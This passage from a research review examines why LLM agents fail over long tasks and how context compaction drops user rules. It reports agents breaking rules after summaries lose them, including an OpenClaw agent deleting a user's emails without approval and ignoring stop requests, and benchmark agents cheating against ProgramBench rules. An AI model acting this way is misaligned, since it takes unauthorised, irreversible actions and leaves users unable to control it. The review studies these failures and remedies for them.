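| FoldAgent | 57.5% | 64.9% | 65.8 | 3.8% | 42.6% |

Every method raised average accuracy for both models. FoldAgent was the best method for Qwen3.5 and the worst of the seven for GLM-4.7. It was also the best of the methods tested on the stronger GLM-5.0, so delegating to sub-agents may require a more capable model. For GLM-4.7, five methods scored within a point of each other, which is too close to rank them because scores on a single benchmark often varied by several points between repeated runs.

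The managed agents also searched much more. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 made about 28 tool calls without management and between 46 and 66 with it, so some of the gain may come from the extra searching. With summaries at a set length, inconclusive endings on BrowseComp fell by 56.8 points, but accuracy rose by only 15.2 because the other 41.6 points became runs that stopped without an answer.

Summarising earlier had a similar effect. When Qwen3.5's harness summarised at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, inconclusive endings on BrowseComp fell from 20.2% to 2.4%. Accuracy went from 45.0% to 46.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

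To compare the methods at the same number of tool calls, the team ran the unmanaged agent up to eight times per question and the managed agents up to four times. They set aside the runs that ended in doubt and took the most common remaining answer. The best managed agent still did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, but the unmanaged agent did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch. More searching therefore doesn't explain the whole gain on the first two benchmarks. This is the study's best evidence that removing old text helps, but it doesn't show whether agents do worse because of the context's length or because of the record of failure in it, since the methods reduce both.

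### Success collapses within sixteen steps

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) argues that agents do worse on long tasks because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The September 2026 study analysed 10,664 trajectories from nine models. In three of its four tasks, the model received a sequence of operations and had to track account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply edits to a string of characters. In the fourth, ToolQA, an agent had to reach the end of a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time.

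A curve of the form r^H fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Success fell most steeply on ToolQA. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
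| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

These success rates fall faster than the formula predicts for a constant r. Doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, so Qwen2.5's 87% at 8 steps should become about 76% at 16, but it was 13%. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per result, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. Later steps must have been less reliable than earlier ones, and a growing context is one possible reason. Another is output that the harness couldn't read as a valid action, which affected 21% of all trajectories and became more common as tasks got longer.

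Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long trajectories to 44% in the last third. The drop may overstate how much the error rate rose. If the measure counts every balance after the first mistake as wrong, accuracy would fall even when the agent makes new mistakes at a constant rate.

Mittal gave the models the same operations in three ways to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. In the natural version, the operations arrived one per turn and the full history stayed in the context. In the compressed version, they also arrived one per turn, but the harness kept only the current state and recent history. In the padded version, they all arrived in a single prompt.

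The models did best in the natural version at every length. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% in the natural version, 50% in the compressed version and 33% in the padded version (converted from the published log-odds slopes of −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40). The decline was significantly steeper in the compressed version, but the difference between the natural and padded versions was not significant. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives failure and warns that cutting the history to save money is likely to backfire.

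### Does this rule out context?

Mittal acknowledges that the compressed version removed the agent's own earlier reasoning. The result shows that losing this reasoning does harm, but it can't show that irrelevant text is harmless. Testing that would require removing only text the agent doesn't need.

The contexts were probably also too short to hurt performance much, since thirty-two brief operations produce far less text than the tens of thousands of tokens a search agent collects. The padded version doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps either, because its prompt gets longer with every added operation.

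The tasks are synthetic, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. Most of the models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024, which is old for a study published in September 2026. Newer models might have a much higher r and be better at correcting their own mistakes.

The study's projections for other benchmarks don't follow from its formula. It gives the average r as 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100. With that r, the formula gives about 2% at 8 steps (0.61^8) and practically zero at 100. No single r fits both projections, because a value that gives 42% at 8 steps gives about 0.002% at 100. Averaging separate curves for each model and task could produce such a slow decline, since a few combinations with r close to 1 would keep the average high, but the paper describes a projection from the average r.

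Mittal calls eventual collapse "a mathematical certainty", which is true only if r stays below one and agents don't recover from mistakes. On a set of hard web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. This shows that a newer agent was still doing useful work after its hundredth step, but it doesn't measure r, because the limit isn't the number of steps a task requires. Some runs failed in ways a longer limit might not fix. In one, the agent spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for a weekend in New York and never wrote the trip plan it had been asked for.

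### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and changed the content of the history. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and only had to look up its number and add it to a running total, because the context contained the plan and all the necessary facts.

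Almost every model got the first turn right. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy also fell over time when each turn was scored only on whether its addition was correct given the previous total, so that an early mistake didn't make all the later turns count as wrong.

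To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varied how many were wrong, and tested the model at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so a longer history did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, although the number of turns was the same. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own mistakes. A plausible cause is that training rewards a model for continuing a text in the way it has gone so far.

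Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

In this experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. Keeping only the most recent turns also helped models that don't reason first. This is the opposite of Mittal's result, but here the model needed only the latest total from the history, so the harness could safely delete the rest.

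Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test, and 48% on a test of household tasks in a simulated home. These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its own history or may be unable to find an alternative.

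The study also shows that r can be very close to one for simple steps. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would require about 99.99% accuracy per step if errors were independent. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 steps, which would require 99.95% under the same assumption.

### Conversations that go wrong early

Performance can also fall in a short conversation with few steps. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, the user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and mention only in later turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he needs 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

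Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when the instruction was spread over several turns than when they received it all at once. When the same pieces were put into one message, the models kept 95.1% of their performance, so splitting and rewording the instruction wasn't the main problem. In a smaller test with two models, performance dropped as soon as the instruction was spread over two turns. Most of these tasks are short, so context length can't explain the drop.

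The models often answered before they had all the information, guessed the missing details, and relied on those guesses in later turns. The gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction also more than doubled, while its best runs got only 16% worse.

The team also tried ending the conversation with a message that repeated everything the user had said. GPT-4o scored 76.6% with this recap and 59.1% without it. But it scored 90.9% when it received the pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. The last message contained all the information in both the recap and single-message tests, so the earlier exchange, including the model's own premature answers, probably caused most of the remaining 14-point gap.

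The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance in the conversations as the other models did. Laban and colleagues suggest that their longer replies contained more assumptions. A reasoning model could ignore its old answers in the addition test because it had all the facts, but in the conversations it had to guess the missing facts or ask for them.

Newer models still have trouble with conversations that develop over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and found that accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with single requests. Users in those conversations also changed their minds, which made the tasks harder. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that also retrieved documents and found that at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

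Later turns can also undo correct work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) gave six models 542 programming tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

### Old tasks in a web agent's history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, came closest to lengthening the context without adding steps to the task. They took 56 web tasks that an agent could complete and split each into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, an agent might first find hotels near an airport, then find restaurants near "that airport". The team inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the context held 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

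o4-mini's success rate fell from 46.2% without the inserted records to 21.2% at 150,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1's fell from 44.4% to 2.7%. Many agents kept repeating a failed action until they reached the step limit, even though their instructions included advice on breaking out of loops.

Length may not be the main cause of this drop. After inserting the records, the team moved the agent to the last web page of the last unrelated task, so it had to navigate back to the right site. GPT-4.1's average success rate over all the lengths with inserted records was 7.0%, so most of its drop appeared even with fewer than 150,000 tokens. Agents that failed to return to the right site often continued the last unrelated task. For example, an agent asked for a park map from Six Flags in Mexico might keep looking for restaurants on Yelp.

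Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, attribute the failures mainly to loops and forgotten goals rather than to failure to retrieve earlier information. Both kinds of failure appear to have been common. GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right site in 72.0% of runs, and o4-mini in 40.9%. In another 37.4% of its runs, o4-mini found the right site but didn't complete the task.

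The team also had the model summarize the history relevant to the current task before each action. This helped three of the models modestly at 150,000 tokens. Occasionally the agent continued the unrelated task even when the summary contained the right information.

### How steps and context combine

The two explanations are compatible if r can change during a run. The probability of completing the task is then a product with a separate reliability for each step:

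r₁ × r₂ × … × r_H

A hypothetical agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right gets all 50 steps of a task right 61% of the time. If that chance falls evenly from 99% to 95% over the task, the agent succeeds only 22% of the time. Longer tasks therefore fail more often even if the growing context does no harm, and more often still if it makes later steps less reliable.

Which of these matters more depends on what the agent needs from the history at each step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored three abilities separately over long runs. As the run got longer, the model made more errors in recognising whether a record had appeared before, but it kept a counter without error and processed each new record about equally well throughout. The errors increased partly because the model mistook new records for repeats and partly because it had to recall records from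 further back. Recall at a constant distance didn't get worse, so a longer run can cause more errors by requiring the agent to recall older information.

A single bad step can also fill the context with failures. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) finds that failures on long web tasks typically start within a few steps, when the agent takes a path it can't recover from or enters a loop. Each further attempt then adds another failure to the history. In such a run, the first mistake comes from an unreliable step, and the text it leaves in the context may make recovery harder.

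The studies that shortened the agent's history differ mainly in what the harness removed. "Keep latest", which discards old tool results but keeps the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, raised accuracy. Mittal's compressed version removed the agent's reasoning, and success declined faster. In *T1* (2026), a project that trained agents on command-line tasks, a configuration error made 98.3% of full summaries fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

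## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised?

Summaries helped the search agents that Xia and colleagues tested, but an agent that continues from a summary has only what the summary contains. If the summary leaves out a rule from the user's first message, the agent no longer has that rule.

### From a full window to a fresh start

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how compaction works in the coding harness OpenCode:

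1. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the number of tokens used with a threshold. Most harnesses set the threshold at 90–95% of the context window.
2. When the context reaches the threshold, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work. The prompt asks what the agent has done, what it is doing now, which files it is changing, what comes next, and why it made important technical decisions. It also asks for the user's requests, constraints and preferences that should persist.
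3. The harness discards the history and starts a new context, which contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

The system prompt survives word for word because the harness inserts it again. Some harnesses also keep the most recent turns or the current files. OpenCode does neither for the user's first message, so a rule stated there survives only if the model writes it into the summary.

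An agent's history is summarised several times in a long run, and each new summary is based partly on the last one. A rule that one summary omits will normally be missing from all later ones. Even if each summary independently keeps a rule 90% of the time, the rule has only a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries.

### Other ways to shorten the history

Salle and colleagues compared ordinary summaries with four variants. The first keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results, and replaces older results with a short placeholder. The names and arguments of the tool calls stay, so the agent can still see which files it opened. If the context still fills up, the harness summarises as usual.

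In another variant, the harness saves the full history to a file before summarising and gives the file's location in the summary, so the agent can look up a missing detail. The other two variants discard more. One removes the model's older reasoning before summarising, and the other has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

Some harnesses, such as the one in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, let the model decide when and how to compact. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, trains its Composer model on tasks that include summarising its own work.

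### Task scores barely move for two of the models

The team ran all its tests in OpenCode, so differences between harnesses couldn't affect the results. The agents worked on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, they wrote the code to reproduce a machine learning paper. In ProgramBench, they rebuilt a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. In PostTrainBench, they trained a small language model further.

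The thresholds ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 each averaged two or fewer compactions per run.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scores hardly changed with the compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to show whether the threshold mattered for any model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

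Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and resume work from them more easily. Alternatively, models built for million-token windows may have had more practice in training at continuing after compaction. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

None of the variants clearly beat ordinary summaries, and some did worse on PaperBench at the lowest threshold. Removing older reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt the other two models. Summaries written by Haiku made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score, but they lowered GPT-5.4's to 0.43 as well, and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18.

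These scores come from very few runs. The team used three of PaperBench's 20 papers and two ProgramBench tasks, with two runs per task and setting, so each PaperBench score averages about six runs. The scores also leave out runs that didn't produce a valid submission, which were common on the other two benchmarks. A change of 20 points is worth taking seriously, but smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

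### The rules that go missing

ProgramBench gives the agent three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program into the submission, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first user message. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check which of them each summary still stated. A human checked 110 of the summaries and mostly agreed with the model. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a rule as still stated when the human had not, so the losses may be slightly larger than reported.

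| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of this rise is probably due to a change in which models are included in the average. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised its history only about five times per run, even at the lowest threshold, so the later averages come mostly from the GPT models, which lose more rules from the start.

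The agents that cheated in these runs had started cheating before the first compaction, so rules missing from the summary can't explain why they began. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include it in the summary, in which case the cheating would cause the omission.

Salle and colleagues studied what happens when a person steers the agent, using 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. They had a model list the 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and checked each against the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They lost 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change.

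Summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as they dropped feature requirements. The ratio is imprecise because only six of the roughly 96 feature requirements (6.2%) were lost, but the gap between the two loss rates is large, at about 30 percentage points.

### Why benchmark scores don't show the loss

In all three benchmarks, the goal is fixed and the agent's work is saved on disk. If a summary omits how far the agent had got with a program, the agent can check the source files. But the ban on using the internet isn't recorded in any file, so the agent can't recover it if the summary leaves it out. A summary can therefore keep everything the agent needs for a high score and still lose the rules it must follow, unless breaking them lowers the score.

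Unlike a feature request, which often leaves a trace in the code, an instruction not to touch a certain folder leaves none. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. The agent can continue without the rule, though not correctly. The summary prompt did ask for constraints, so a general request to include them isn't enough.

### What agents do once the rule is gone

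Losing a rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break rules after compaction. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a series of ordinary tasks, the user asked for something the rule prohibited. A program then checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule, for example by including an outside address. Seven models each did nine tasks three times.

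| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen notes that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than when the rule was never stated. Each figure comes from 27 sessions, so that difference could be due to chance. Across all seven models overall, compaction did less harm than having no rule.

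Violations rose by 50 points for five company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for four general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often follow the safety rules even when the context doesn't state them, but they can't apply a company's spending limit unless it is in the context.

In one test, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when given a summary that omitted it, but in none when the same summary included it. This is strong evidence that omitting the rule caused the violations, though only for one model.

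Chen also swapped summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the model writing the summary, not the agent using it, determines the outcome. That slightly overstates the result, because the agent also made a difference. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek.

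The summaries in these tests were unusually short, which probably raised the violation rates. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that included the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. So the 30% average is not an estimate of the rate for commercial agents.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in simulated workplaces, where agents did tasks such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. The agents always had a permitted way to finish the task, and nobody tried to mislead them. No run ended in an unauthorised action when the summary kept the limits on the agent's authority, but 87% did when the summary omitted them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% does not measure how often summarising loses them.

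### An inbox and a missing instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In posts that Willison reproduces, she wrote that she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent lost her original instruction. It began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

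This is Yue's own diagnosis, and some details complicate it. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it at least three times to stop, because those messages were new. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. But that reply is weak evidence that it remembered, because her question restated the rule.

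Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on her case. An agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under a nearly identical instruction until its context passed 100,000 tokens. The harness then compacted the history, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything.

The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions and lost it in the other 75. The agent made unapproved deletions in 2 of the 25 sessions with the instruction (8%) and 28 of the 75 without it (37%).

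When the user's next message restated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Repeating a rule may not be enough if the summary describes the task as something the rule forbids.

### How many constraints survive?

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and web research, usually in the first message, and checked whether the constraints survived compaction. On average, 17% did, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% of the constraints in one setting and 6.7% in another.

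The chat histories made the test harder than most real use. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date, even though the instruction began with "For the rest of this session". But the losses were also large in unaltered coding runs, where no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written into real software problem reports.

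That is far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models as summarisers, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. The problem reports also appeared only at the start of the run, but chat users can give instructions shortly before compaction. The share that survives probably depends heavily on the summarising model and on how recently the user stated the constraint.

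In the experiments with inserted constraints, most summarisers kept a constraint more often when it was near the end of the history, just before the summary prompt. In the tool-use histories, they kept around 90% of constraints when the input was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as the input grew. Compacting earlier might therefore preserve more constraints in each summary, but it also means more summaries and more chances to lose one.

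Users can slightly improve the odds that a constraint survives summarisation. In one setup, calling the constraint important raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0%, and repeating it also helped. Of the five types of constraint in the experiment, instructions about how to work were the least likely to survive.

### Prohibitions that fade without a summary

A model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), models investigated a software fault. At the second turn they read a file with eight formatting rules, five of which were prohibitions. Later, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed each rule in that report. Each figure is based on 30 conversations.

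| Rule | Report at turn 5 | Report at turn 16 | Report at turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

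Gamage concludes that models gradually stop following bans but keep following requirements. The table supports this for the bans on bullet points and code blocks, but models mostly kept following the other bans. Qwen 3.5 also often failed to follow a requirement, ending its report with the audit tag less than half the time at every length. Gemma 4 31B followed all the rules almost perfectly. Gamage's title is therefore too general, though some models clearly stop following some bans.

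Gamage thinks the growing context draws attention away from the rules. Consistent with this, adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions lowered Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 from 60% to 10%. Copying is another possible cause. The model can copy a required label from its earlier replies, but avoiding bullet points leaves no example to copy. Once it has used bullet points, those examples make it more likely to use them again. These rules only concern formatting, and models might follow a ban on deleting files much more reliably.

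Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions before compliance falls below half, which would mean at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral.

### Keeping the rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to put rules where the harness doesn't summarise them. In Chen's tests on company policies, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a preserved system message. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. OpenClaw has a file for lasting instructions, MEMORY.md, that survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Yue's agent added her rule to that file after the deletions.

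For rules outside the system message, Chen had the harness store the exact wording and reinsert it after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. It didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which read only the user's messages and kept a separate list of the rules it found. The list captured 90% to 95% of them. With the list placed after the summary, agents chose the permitted one of two options in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing.

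Keeping constraints in a separate list worked much better than improving the summary prompt. When Wang and colleagues told the summariser to keep constraints, it still kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat histories, compared with 90% for the list. As they describe it, the small model adds each new constraint to the list, but if a user later gave permission to delete the emails, the old rule would also have to be removed.
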